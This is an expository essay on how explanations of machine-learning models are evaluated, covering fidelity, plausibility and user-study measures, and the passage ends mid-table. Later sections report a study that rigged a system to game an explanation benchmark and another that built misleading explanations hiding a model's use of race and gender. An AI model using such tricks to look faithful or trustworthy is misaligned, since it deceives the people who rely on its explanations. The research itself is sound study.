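# Objective and Subjective Criteria for Judging Explanations, and the View of Explanation as a Social Process

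## What is judged when an explanation is judged

People often judge explanations, for example when they mark exam answers or listen to a doctor, and they use two kinds of criteria. Objective criteria concern how well the explanation matches the thing it explains, such as whether the causes it gives are the real ones. Subjective criteria concern the person who receives it, such as whether she understands it and can now do what she wanted to do. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied what makes an explanation good. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), who try to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people, have a more practical reason to study this question, because they have to decide which of their methods work.

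Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that averages several hundred decision trees, and an applicant who is refused asks why. The bank could send her a printout of every tree with her path through it marked. The printout would be accurate, since her score is the average of the results of those paths, but hardly anyone could learn anything from it. The bank could instead send a one-line letter saying that her income is too low for a loan of this size, which she would understand at once. But the letter would be wrong if the model gave her income almost no weight and she was refused because of the age of her car.

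Regulators and courts have had to deal with both failures. US rules require a lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on those rules by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which the letter does not do. A lender must even give "age of automobile" as the reason if that was the reason, although the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The printout fails a test that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently "concise and intelligible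 explanation", but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

Both bodies use both kinds of standard, though. The European court also asks for a description of the procedure "actually applied", and the US commentary adds that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

### The question behind an explanation

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology offer XAI, calls the one who gives an explanation the explainer and the one who receives it the explainee. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else, but often leaves the second half of the question unspoken. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls what happened the fact and the alternative that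 did not happen the foil.

In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told that she was hot. That answer works if the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, is leaving the door shut, but it fails if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

The loan applicant's question has several possible foils. She may want to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, why it refused her but lent to a colleague on the same salary, or why it refused her this year but lent to her last year. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, sort contrastive questions the same way, as contrasts between properties of one object, between objects, or between times. They also allow for a plain question with no foil, which they think people ask mainly out of curiosity, though Miller reports that most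 scholars in the area hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. "The age of your car" may correctly explain why the bank refused her rather than approving her, but it doesn't explain why the bank lent to her colleague instead if the colleague's car is just as old. So even checking whether an explanation is correct requires knowing which question it answers.

A foil is an outcome that did not occur, here an approved loan. It is easy to confuse with the counterfactual in theories of causation, which is a situation where the supposed cause is missing, here the same applicant with a newer car. An explanation is also easy to confuse with a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. Miller takes this distinction from the computer scientists Biran and Cotton. For example, the bank could justify its refusal with default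 statistics that its model never used.

### Explanations of models

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of features (income, age of car, length of residence) and returns an output such as a score. Many of the explanations that XAI researchers test are local, meaning they concern one output for one input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines two common forms. A feature attribution gives every feature a number for its importance to the output, so a model with *d* features gets *d* numbers. A rationale picks out a set of features as important, without numbers. Developers commonly get a rationale from an attribution by keeping the *k* features with the highest values. If the bank's method gave age of the car 0.40, length of residence 0.15 and income 0.02, a two-item rationale would name age of the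 car and length of residence.

A US lender's refusal notice is in effect a rationale. It lists the principal reasons without weights, and the commentary lets the lender write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. Shanklin and colleagues examine one US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons from feature attributions.

The source of an explanation also matters. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) separates intrinsic explanations, which people read off a model built to be transparent, from post-hoc explanations, which a separate technique produces for a model already trained. *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning* (Schneider and Handali, 2019) describes one post-hoc approach, which is to build a simple surrogate model that approximates the complicated one and then explain the surrogate.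 The well-known method LIME works this way. Because an approximation can be inaccurate, an important question for post-hoc explanations is their fidelity, or how accurately they represent what the model does.

Yang and colleagues treat intrinsic explanations as having full fidelity from the start. That seems fair for a complete decision tree, but less obviously so for what an explainer then tells people about the tree. Pinto and Paquette (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that even a decision tree or a linear regression needs some explanation to connect the model's internals to a user's understanding. Every tree in the bank's printout is readable, for example, but somebody still has to find the car in it.

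### Three senses of the word

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo had noted that "explanation" can mean a process or a product. Miller divides the process again, which gives three senses:

- the cognitive process, in which someone works out the causes of an event, perhaps relative to a foil, and selects some of them as the explanation;
- the product, which is the explanation that results;
- the social process, in which explainer and explainee interact so that knowledge passes from one to the other, usually with the aim that the explainee has enough information to understand the causes.

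At the bank, an attribution program and the analyst who reads its output do the cognitive work, or the closest equivalent. The list of reasons is the product. The letter, the applicant's phone call and the clerk's reply make up the social process.

Fidelity is a property of the product. One can check the list of reasons against the model, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone posts the letter. An inaccurate list usually counts against the search for causes as well, but the fault can lie in the selection. For example, the program may rank the car first and the analyst may remove it because it looks odd. Understanding and usefulness are results of the social process, and they depend on wording, timing and the chance to ask questions as well as on the list. Plausibility, or how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people, is harder to classify. It is a judgement about the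 product, but people reach it by comparing the product with their own expectations, not necessarily with the model.

Miller observes that the explainer and explainee may want different things, so judging the social process also requires deciding whose goal counts. If a company wants a customer's trust while the customer wants to understand the decision, a less likely but more convincing explanation could serve the company better. The letter about income might be a success for the bank in this sense.

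Some of the dispute about whether the quality of an explanation depends on the user arises because writers mean different things by "quality". *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues that it does depend on the user, because to explain is always to explain something to someone, and that a universal definition of a good explanation is therefore impossible. But the paper assumes fidelity and considers only "perceivable quality", so this argument does not conflict with the use of computed scores to measure fidelity.

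### Two distinctions under one pair of names

This literature uses "objective" and "subjective" to draw two different distinctions. The first is whether the standard depends on the user, so that the verdict can change with the person, their knowledge or their task. The second is what kind of evidence the evaluator collects, which can be a computation or a measured performance (objective) or people's reports of their own impressions (subjective).

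Schneider and Handali follow earlier authors in splitting interpretability into an "objective" measure, how far the explanation helps the explainee perform a task, and a "subjective" one, how far the explainee accepts it. Both vary with the explainee and differ only in the evidence they use. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, likewise count the time a user spends and the tasks a user completes as objective. Yang and colleagues instead class easy comprehension and quick responses as subjective, because different groups of users will differ in them, so the two papers classify the same measurement of time differently.

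Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) use "objective" in both senses in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*. They first define objective criteria as those with a machine outcome and subjective criteria as those with a human outcome. Later they recommend appropriate trust as an "objective metric" for the user's side, although it has a human outcome. Appropriate trust is roughly a user's accuracy in following a system's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. It is subjective in the first sense because it depends on the user, but objective in the second because it is measured by what the user does.

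The table below combines the two distinctions. It includes forward simulation, a test in which people predict a model's output from the input and the explanation.

| | Evidence from computation or performance | Evidence from self-report |
|---|---|---|
| **User-independent standard** | Fidelity scores, such as the change in a model's output when one deletes the features that a rationale names | Ratings of fidelity, such as answers to "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" |
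| **User-dependent standard** | Forward simulation; speed and accuracy on a task; appropriate trust | Satisfaction ratings; ratings of plausibility; ratings of how predictable a system feels |

Fidelity scores belong at the top left because the calculation is the same whoever the explainee is. Schneider and Handali make this point about personalised explanations. In their example, a model recognises a bird mainly from its body, and a highlighted image shows this. A user who identifies birds by their heads gets a version that highlights the head. The same standard applies to this version, so it has lost fidelity if the model could not have reached its decision from the head.

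The top right cell is the odd one. Its sample question comes from an experiment by Hase and Bansal. Schuff and colleagues report that the ratings in that experiment did not predict how well people could anticipate the model's behavior. This is unsurprising, since participants were reporting an impression of something they could not inspect. The words "show me" also make the question partly about the reader. Even so, Löfström and colleagues note a proposal to include users' own assessments when measuring fidelity.

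User-independent criteria include more than fidelity. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, measures plausibility as the overlap between the region of a medical image that an explanation highlights and a reference region, such as the known position of a lesion. Once the reference is fixed, the score is the same for every explainee. The score does not show whether the model used the highlighted region. Clinicians' ratings of how sensible the highlighting looks would also be called plausibility, but they would belong at the bottom right.

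Forward simulation shows most clearly why both distinctions are needed. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) specify that participants must reproduce the model's output whatever the true answer is, so a participant who correctly predicts the model's mistake scores a point. The marking doesn't rely on impressions, but the score depends on the person as well as the explanation. A patient data scientist would score far higher with the loan printout than the applicant would.

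According to Pinto and Paquette, forward simulation tests both the explanation's accuracy and people's understanding of it, since they can only succeed if the explanation is accurate and they have understood it. A participant may therefore fail because the explanation misdescribed the model or because they misread the explanation. Success is ambiguous too. Pinto and Paquette built a questionnaire around a neural network that detects students "gaming" a tutoring program. Participants see a grid of five consecutive student actions, described by 24 features, along with the patterns the network has learned, and say whether the network would flag those actions. The features have labels like v07, with no meanings given. The two researchers concede that anyone who can match patterns in a grid can do this without understanding what the model is for. A participant may also do well by ignoring the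 explanation and guessing what a sensible model would predict, so the test needs a comparison group that sees no explanation.

The distinction between the table's columns matters because performance and self-report can give different results. Schuff and colleagues compared the two in a study of 200 online workers. Each participant studied 20 decisions by a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, predicted its decisions on new sentences, and then rated how predictable the system was on a six-item scale. The correlation between ratings and correct predictions was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants gave higher ratings when explanations were shown as heatmaps over the words than as bar charts of the same information, but the format did not affect how many predictions were correct. Random noise in the system made predictions worse but did not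 change the ratings.

People who rated the system as more predictable did predict it somewhat better in a statistical model that also accounted for trust and several other factors. The study used only one task, and Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants' own feel for the mood of a sentence gave them an illusion of understanding. But *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also found a mismatch between survey answers and performance, using a different set-up. Explanations that people could act on improved their performance, but the survey answers showed no significant difference between those explanations, placebic ones (statements in the form of an explanation that give no new information) and no explanation at all.

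### How published schemes sort the criteria

Several later schemes for evaluating explanations start from Doshi-Velez and Kim's, which has three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system, or students use a homework-hint program and then take a test. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal proxy for explanation quality.

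These levels rank tests by realism and cost, and they do not match the divisions in the table. Human-grounded evaluation includes forward simulation, but also asking people for their opinion on which of two explanations is better. Functionally grounded evaluation differs from measuring fidelity, although both can be done without participants. For example, Doshi-Velez and Kim mention scoring a model by its sparsity, on the assumption that people find sparse models easier to understand. The score is a computed guess at a quality that depends on the user, and they recommend such proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

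Löfström and colleagues drew their scheme from fifteen earlier surveys. They reduced the many overlapping names to eleven groups of criteria and divided these among three aspects:

- the model (performance, fairness, privacy, reliability);
- the explanation (fidelity, plus four criteria such as whether identical cases get identical explanations);
- the user (appropriate trust and satisfaction).

More than half of the surveys named performance, fidelity, appropriate trust and satisfaction as necessary. None of them gave a threshold for appropriate trust, and Löfström and colleagues found none for the other criteria either. Criteria in the model aspect concern the model being explained rather than the explanation. A lending model can discriminate against a protected group even if its explanation is excellent, and the explanation may be how people discover the discrimination.

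The framework from Lago and colleagues has four criteria: consistency under small changes to the input, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Pinto and Paquette arrange nearly the same criteria in a hierarchy. Usefulness is the goal, and it requires both fidelity and intelligibility (how well the intended user can understand the explanation). An explanation can have one without the other. The loan printout has only fidelity and the letter has only intelligibility, so neither is useful under this scheme. Fidelity in turn requires stability, meaning similar explanations for similar inputs, and intelligibility requires plausibility.

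The link between intelligibility and plausibility looks doubtful. Pinto and Paquette themselves remark that an explanation with high fidelity and low plausibility is a sign that something is wrong with the model, and only someone who understands the explanation can recognize that sign. The applicant may follow the reason and still think it absurd that her car counted against her. Pinto and Paquette are more cautious about stability, and allow that a badly overfitted model, one that has learned the noise in its training data, might have accurate but unstable explanations.

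Researchers also disagree about the fidelity requirement. Some hold that an approximate explanation can give particular users enough understanding for particular tasks. Pinto and Paquette grant that perfect fidelity may be unnecessary in some contexts, but they still insist on a high level, with a minimum threshold for each of the two conditions. They do not specify either threshold.

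## Fidelity: whether an explanation matches the model

Fidelity, also called faithfulness or correctness, is the accuracy with which an explanation represents the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper on language-processing models, describes a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's "true reasoning process". Shanklin and colleagues use a definition that is easier to test, which is that the explanation should accurately reflect the model's behavior for a particular input. Most measures follow this second definition, because they compare the explanation only with the scores that the model returns. They would not distinguish between two programs that return the same score for every input but calculate it in different ways.

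Fidelity depends only on how well the explanation matches the model, not on the user, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of fidelity should not rely on human judgment either. In their view, evaluators should not ask people whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone able to answer would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue against comparing the explanation with reasons that people have marked as correct, because those reasons support the right answer, and a faithful explanation is also needed when the model gives a wrong one.

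They also say that fidelity should not be inferred from how well users perform. Their example is an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

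Jacovi and Goldberg think fidelity should be a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it is wrong. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or a given region of inputs.

### How to measure it

Write *s*(*x*) for the score that a model gives to the output being explained when the input is *x*. For the loan applicant, this is the score in favor of refusing her. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, applies to feature attributions. The evaluator changes the input by some amount *I*, uses the attribution to predict how much the score will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change:

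infidelity = average over *I* of [ *φ*·*I* − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

Here *φ* is the list of attributions, and *φ*·*I* means multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature and adding up the results. If every feature is either present (1) or absent (0) and the evaluator removes some of them, *φ*·*I* is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. A perfect attribution has an infidelity of zero. The formula doesn't specify which changes to try or how often, so the evaluator has to decide.

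For rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, defined two measures. With *R* for the set of features in the rationale, they are:

- sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)
- comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

Sufficiency is the score lost when the model sees only the rationale. Despite the name, lower is better, because a small loss means the rationale alone is almost enough to support the output. Comprehensiveness is the score lost when the model sees everything except the rationale, and higher is better.

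To apply these measures to an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues first turn it into a rationale made of its highest-scoring words. They set its length to the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked in that dataset. Annotators therefore have some influence on the result, but it doesn't vary between explainees. The researchers also average the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. The scores depend on the model and are hard to interpret alone, so the benchmark includes scores for random rankings. On film reviews, rationales from LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random ones.

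An evaluator who knows the true explanation can skip these experiments and measure how much the explanation being tested overlaps with it. One common score is intersection over union, the number of features that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in at least one. But the true explanation of a trained network is usually unavailable. Finding it would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation was supposed to provide, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on computed measures of explanation quality.

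Researchers therefore construct data for which they know the answer. For example, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which were informative. This only establishes which features a good model should use, and a network trained on the data might still pick up an accidental pattern in the other 12. The problem is worse with references made by people. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) warn in *F-Fidelity* that such references record how humans understand the data, which may not be how the model decides. Overlap with them is closer to what the FDA researchers called plausibility.

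### An example with three features

Suppose the bank's model looks for three warning signs, each either present (1) or absent (0). *A* is a missed loan payment, *B* is a missed card payment and *C* is a recent change of address. The denial score is

*s* = 0.1 + 0.5 × max(*A*, *B*) + 0.3 × *C*

Either missed payment adds 0.5 to the score, and a second one adds nothing more. The applicant has all three warning signs, so her score is 0.9. The table shows the two rationale measures for several possible rationales.

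| Rationale | Score if only these are kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score if these are removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*A*} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {*C*} | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {*A*, *C*} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {*A*, *B*} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| {*A*, *B*, *C*} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

{*A*} is a better rationale than {*C*} by sufficiency but a worse one by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. The missed loan payment alone adds 0.5 to the score, more than the change of address can add. But if the bank deleted the missed loan payment from her record, her score would stay at 0.9, because the missed card payment would still trigger the same penalty.

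Even though the whole model is known here, the overlap score depends on which features count as the true explanation. If all three count, {*A*} and {*C*} tie at one third. If only the pair with the largest joint effect, {*A*, *B*}, counts, then {*A*} scores one half and {*C*} scores zero. The scoring formula does not specify which set to use, so someone has to choose it.

Attributions have a similar problem. (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) divides the 0.5 equally between the two missed payments, while (0, 0, 0.3) assigns zero to both.

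| Features removed | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | Fall predicted by (0, 0, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *B* | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *C* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *A* and *B* together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, (0, 0, 0.3) has an infidelity of 0 and (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) has an infidelity of about 0.04. If the evaluator removes *A* and *B* together, the order reverses. The attribution (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) now predicts the fall exactly, while (0, 0, 0.3) predicts no fall and has an infidelity of 0.25.

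Both attributions come from well-known methods. Occlusion removes each feature alone and records the change in the score, which gives (0, 0, 0.3). Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all possible orders of adding the features, which gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). Yeh and colleagues proved that occlusion minimises infidelity when the evaluator removes single features, and that Shapley values minimise it when the evaluator removes sets of features with a particular weighting. The evaluator's choice of what to remove therefore largely determines which method scores better.

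The overlap between *A* and *B* causes the problem in this example. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this kind assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. If each missed payment added 0.25 regardless of the other, (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) would predict the effect of every possible removal, and the pattern would not matter. Features in real models rarely contribute this independently. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a score with four features for which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each ranked a different one of three attributions first. They think the measures test different claims about the model, and that the choice between them must depend on the purpose of the explanation.

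### Inputs the model has never seen

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all require the evaluator to change the input and run the model again. This is harmless in the example, where the formula is meant for every combination of features, but it can cause problems with a trained network. If an evaluator paints part of a photograph black and the score falls, the model may have lost information it was using, or it may be reacting to a kind of black patch that never occurred in its training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The effect can be large enough to mislead evaluators. Zheng and colleagues found that a standard removal measure sometimes rated completely random explanations above explanations that agreed with the reference.

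The evaluator must also decide what replaces the removed features. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. It ranked the methods by deletion, which measures how fast the classifier's score falls as the evaluator replaces pixels, starting with those the method rates most important. The ranking changed considerably depending on the replacement, such as a constant, random noise or a local average.

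They also proved that this happens with a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the features. Replacing a feature with zero changes the score by the feature's weight times its value. Adding random noise to the feature changes the score by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value. So methods that rank features by weight times value are optimal under the first replacement, and methods that rank them by weight alone are optimal under the second. This result is more worrying than the one for photographs, because a linear model is about as easy to explain as a model can be.

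Picard and colleagues examined a second measure, insertion, which starts from an image with every pixel replaced and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but 80% of the score came from steps at which the image was still far from anything natural. No existing replacement both removed information and kept the image close to the training data, so they designed one by searching for images that leave the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This improved the trade-off between the two goals, but insertion still requires choosing a replacement.

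Hooker and colleagues avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining. In their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the evaluator removes from all the data the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. They tested a ranking that put the 12 useless features of a 16-feature dataset first. Accuracy held up, as it should, until 75% of the features had gone and the informative ones started to disappear.

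But retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the procedure evaluates new parameters instead of the original ones, and *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose that applicants with missed payments nearly always have low savings too, and that the bank's model uses only the missed payments. After the evaluator removes the data on missed payments and retrains, the new model can use savings instead, so accuracy barely falls and a correct explanation of the bank's model looks wrong. Zheng and colleagues explain that retraining can also leak information, because the pattern of gaps in an image may reveal the answer to the new model.

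Their compromise, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing. The same copy is used for every explanation method under comparison, so it cannot learn from the pattern of parts that any one method removes. To test an explanation, they remove a random selection of its top features, never a larger share of the input than was missing during fine-tuning. To check the measure, they made good explanation methods worse in steps by adding random errors, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did on images, text and time series. The check is sensible, but the scores still describe a fine-tuned copy rather than the original model.

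*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the language model itself with words masked at random, so that the model being tested is the same one people use. A statistical test then checks whether masked inputs are still unusual for the model. Masked inputs passed consistently only when the fine-tuning had included masking. Passing the test does not prove that none of the inputs are unusual.

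*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes making this requirement part of the definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and if developers have also trained the model to handle inputs changed in those ways. This gives the measurement a clear meaning, but it is of little use to an auditor examining a model trained in the ordinary way. An attribution for such a model would fail the definition even if all its predictions were accurate.

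Unfamiliar inputs also make it possible to cheat. *ERASER*'s measures need the model's score on shortened texts, and a program can often recognise that a text has been shortened. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this by adding a detector so that the system can treat shortened texts differently. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, although the rationales were no better and the system's performance on the task did not change. A high score is therefore weak evidence of fidelity when the people who built the system wanted it to score well.

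### Checks on the measures themselves

Several groups have tested whether fidelity measures are reliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, an early study by Tomsett and colleagues, examined measures for image explanations. According to the summary in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method that came first on one measure often came last on another. Some measures also depended strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented. The summary recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

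Disagreement shows that the measures cannot all be measuring the same quantity, but not which of them is wrong. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to find out by using a model whose workings they could read. They trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background. For each of 2,000 further images, they took the pixels the tree had used as the explanation, weighted by a standard measure of how useful each split is to the tree. They reasoned that this explanation was perfect, so every fidelity measure should give it a perfect score.

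None of the measures gave a perfect result. Two measures that correlate attributions with changes in the score averaged 0.79 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Region perturbation, the average fall in the score as one removes the top-ranked regions, was 0.22. Infidelity should have been 0 but averaged 6 and reached 481 on one image. The researchers then repeated the experiment with textured backgrounds, which make a blacked-out patch much more conspicuous. The two correlations fell to 0.30 and 0.49, average infidelity rose to about 86 million, and region perturbation hardly changed.

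Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current fidelity measures are not reliable enough for real use. The collapse on textured backgrounds supports the worry about unfamiliar inputs. The first set of results is harder to interpret, because it is not obvious that a perfect explanation should get a perfect score on these measures. A split's usefulness in building the tree does not predict how much one image's score will change if a pixel changes, which is what infidelity tests. With region perturbation, the score in the loan example can never fall by more than 0.8, even if the evaluator removes everything, so no explanation could reach 1. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from a mismatch in scale, even when the explanation identifies the right pixels.

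The newest large check, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), is somewhat more encouraging, as it found moderate to strong agreement among several fidelity measures. It applied 13 explanation methods to models that read documents such as scanned forms, and scored the results with 17 measures across eight datasets. Because these models take in text, layout and images together, the researchers first tested combinations of replacement values for each kind of input, to limit the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Monotonicity proved unreliable, as did a version of infidelity that replaces features with noisy values.

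Agreement among fidelity measures is weaker evidence if the measures share the same errors. They may, because most of them work by removing features and measuring how the model's score changes. Occlusion, the method that did best overall in *DocXEval*, produces its attributions in the same way. It may be the most faithful of the 13 methods, but it also had an advantage in this kind of test.

Similar measures exist for the reasoning that language models write before answering. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared one of them with human labels, and it scored 0.35 at separating faithful from unfaithful reasoning, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

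### Stability and brevity

Stability and brevity are also user-independent, since an evaluator can compute both without knowing who the explanation is for. Dembinsky and colleagues list them with fidelity in their review, but call them continuity and parsimony.

Yeh and colleagues measure stability by how much the attribution can change when the input changes by no more than a small, fixed amount. If two applicants differ by one dollar of income and get almost the same score, very different explanations would suggest that at least one is wrong. But Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is one that never changes. A bank that blamed every refusal on income would give perfectly stable explanations, even if income was not always the reason. However, when the researchers averaged attributions over small variations of the input, the explanations became more stable and, in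 most cases, more faithful to the model.

Brevity matters because the other measures can reward length. In the loan example, the rationale that names all three features has the best sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness, and for any model a rationale that includes the whole input has a sufficiency of zero. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes counting the rules in an explanation, or the features behind it, and subtracting a penalty from the system's performance score:

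penalty = *λ* × (size − *c*), or zero if the size is no more than *c*

With *λ* = 0.005 and *c* = 1, an explanation with five rules receives a penalty of 0.02. The difficult part is choosing *c*, the longest an explanation can be without a penalty. Rosenfeld suggests about seven features might be right, and recommends user studies to find out.

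## Plausibility, satisfaction, understanding and usefulness

A bank could send a letter with perfect fidelity and still not know whether it had done the applicant any good. Four other criteria concern the person who receives the explanation:

- Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems. Researchers compare the explanation with reasons that people have written or marked, or they ask people to rate it.
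- Satisfaction is how good, clear or helpful a person reports an explanation to be. The usual measure is a questionnaire, often with answers from 1 to 7.
- Understanding, in this context, is knowing how the model behaves. The measure is forward simulation, with and without the explanation.
- Usefulness is how far an explanation helps a person do what they wanted it for. The measure is success at that task, again compared with having no explanation.

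An explanation can meet any one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her income is too low. She finds this believable but not satisfying, because her income is the same as last year, when the bank approved a similar loan. The bank might instead send a warmer letter, saying that it carefully reviewed her whole financial record and regrets that her score fell just short. She might give that letter the highest rating in a survey and still be unable to predict the bank's decision on any other application.

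If the bank instead explained that its model refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, she could predict the decision for each of her neighbours. But she moved eight months ago and needs the money now, so knowing this doesn't help her get the loan. The bank could also tell her that she would have got the loan if she had a newer car. If she buys one and gets the loan, the explanation was useful, even if she still thinks the reason is absurd.

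### Agreement with people's reasons

HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions, is a typical example of a dataset for comparing explanations with human reasons. A system reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question, and picks out the sentences that support its answer. These are compared with the sentences that annotators considered necessary.

One question asks for the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. The annotators marked two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area. A system answered correctly, but it picked the first of these sentences and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Half of its choices were right (a precision of 0.5), and it found half of the marked sentences (a recall of 0.5). The usual score, F1, combines the two numbers:

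F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is also 0.5.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* compared scores of this kind with people's ratings. Seventy-five online workers each rated the output of one of 15 systems, ten of them real entries in the HotpotQA ranking and five built from the annotations. Most of the correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5. The paper also reports earlier results for free-text explanations. In one study, the best of ten overlap scores correlated with human ratings at 0.29. In another, the best of eleven correlated at 0.39, while two different human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

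So the two ways of measuring plausibility are not interchangeable, because an explanation can match the annotators' choices and still strike a reader as unhelpful. The link between the two measures may also weaken over time. Among newer HotpotQA systems, whose developers had been competing on a version of F1, the correlation with ratings fell and in some cases became negative. That result comes from only ten real systems with five raters each, so it is suggestive at best.

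### Two systems with the same explanation

The same paper uses a thought experiment to separate plausibility from fidelity. System A gives an answer and an explanation that describes its reasoning accurately and convinces the user. Someone then replaces A with system B, which gives the same answer and explanation but reasons differently. The explanation is just as plausible, because the user sees what she saw before, but it has lost fidelity, because it no longer describes how the system reasons.

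For example, model A might refuse the loan applicant because of her missed payments and model B because of her postcode, while the bank cites missed payments in both cases. A plausibility score should stay the same when B replaces A, while a fidelity score should fall, so no single score can measure both. Averaging two separate scores does not help either, because an explanation with a plausibility of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.3 would get the same average as one with the numbers reversed, although the first could deceive people and the second would merely fail to convince them.

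The argument shows only that plausibility and fidelity can vary separately. They may often go together in practice, for instance when a good medical model relies on the same signs as a doctor.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, did roughly the reverse, keeping the model fixed and varying how acceptable its explanation looked. Their model used data from US state courts to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which of the 37 features such a model should use. The students most wanted it to include earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but left out earlier jail terms and failures to appear.

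They also built three sets of if-then rules to explain this model. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the rule sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Fidelity here means the share of new cases in which the rules gave the same prediction as the model.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
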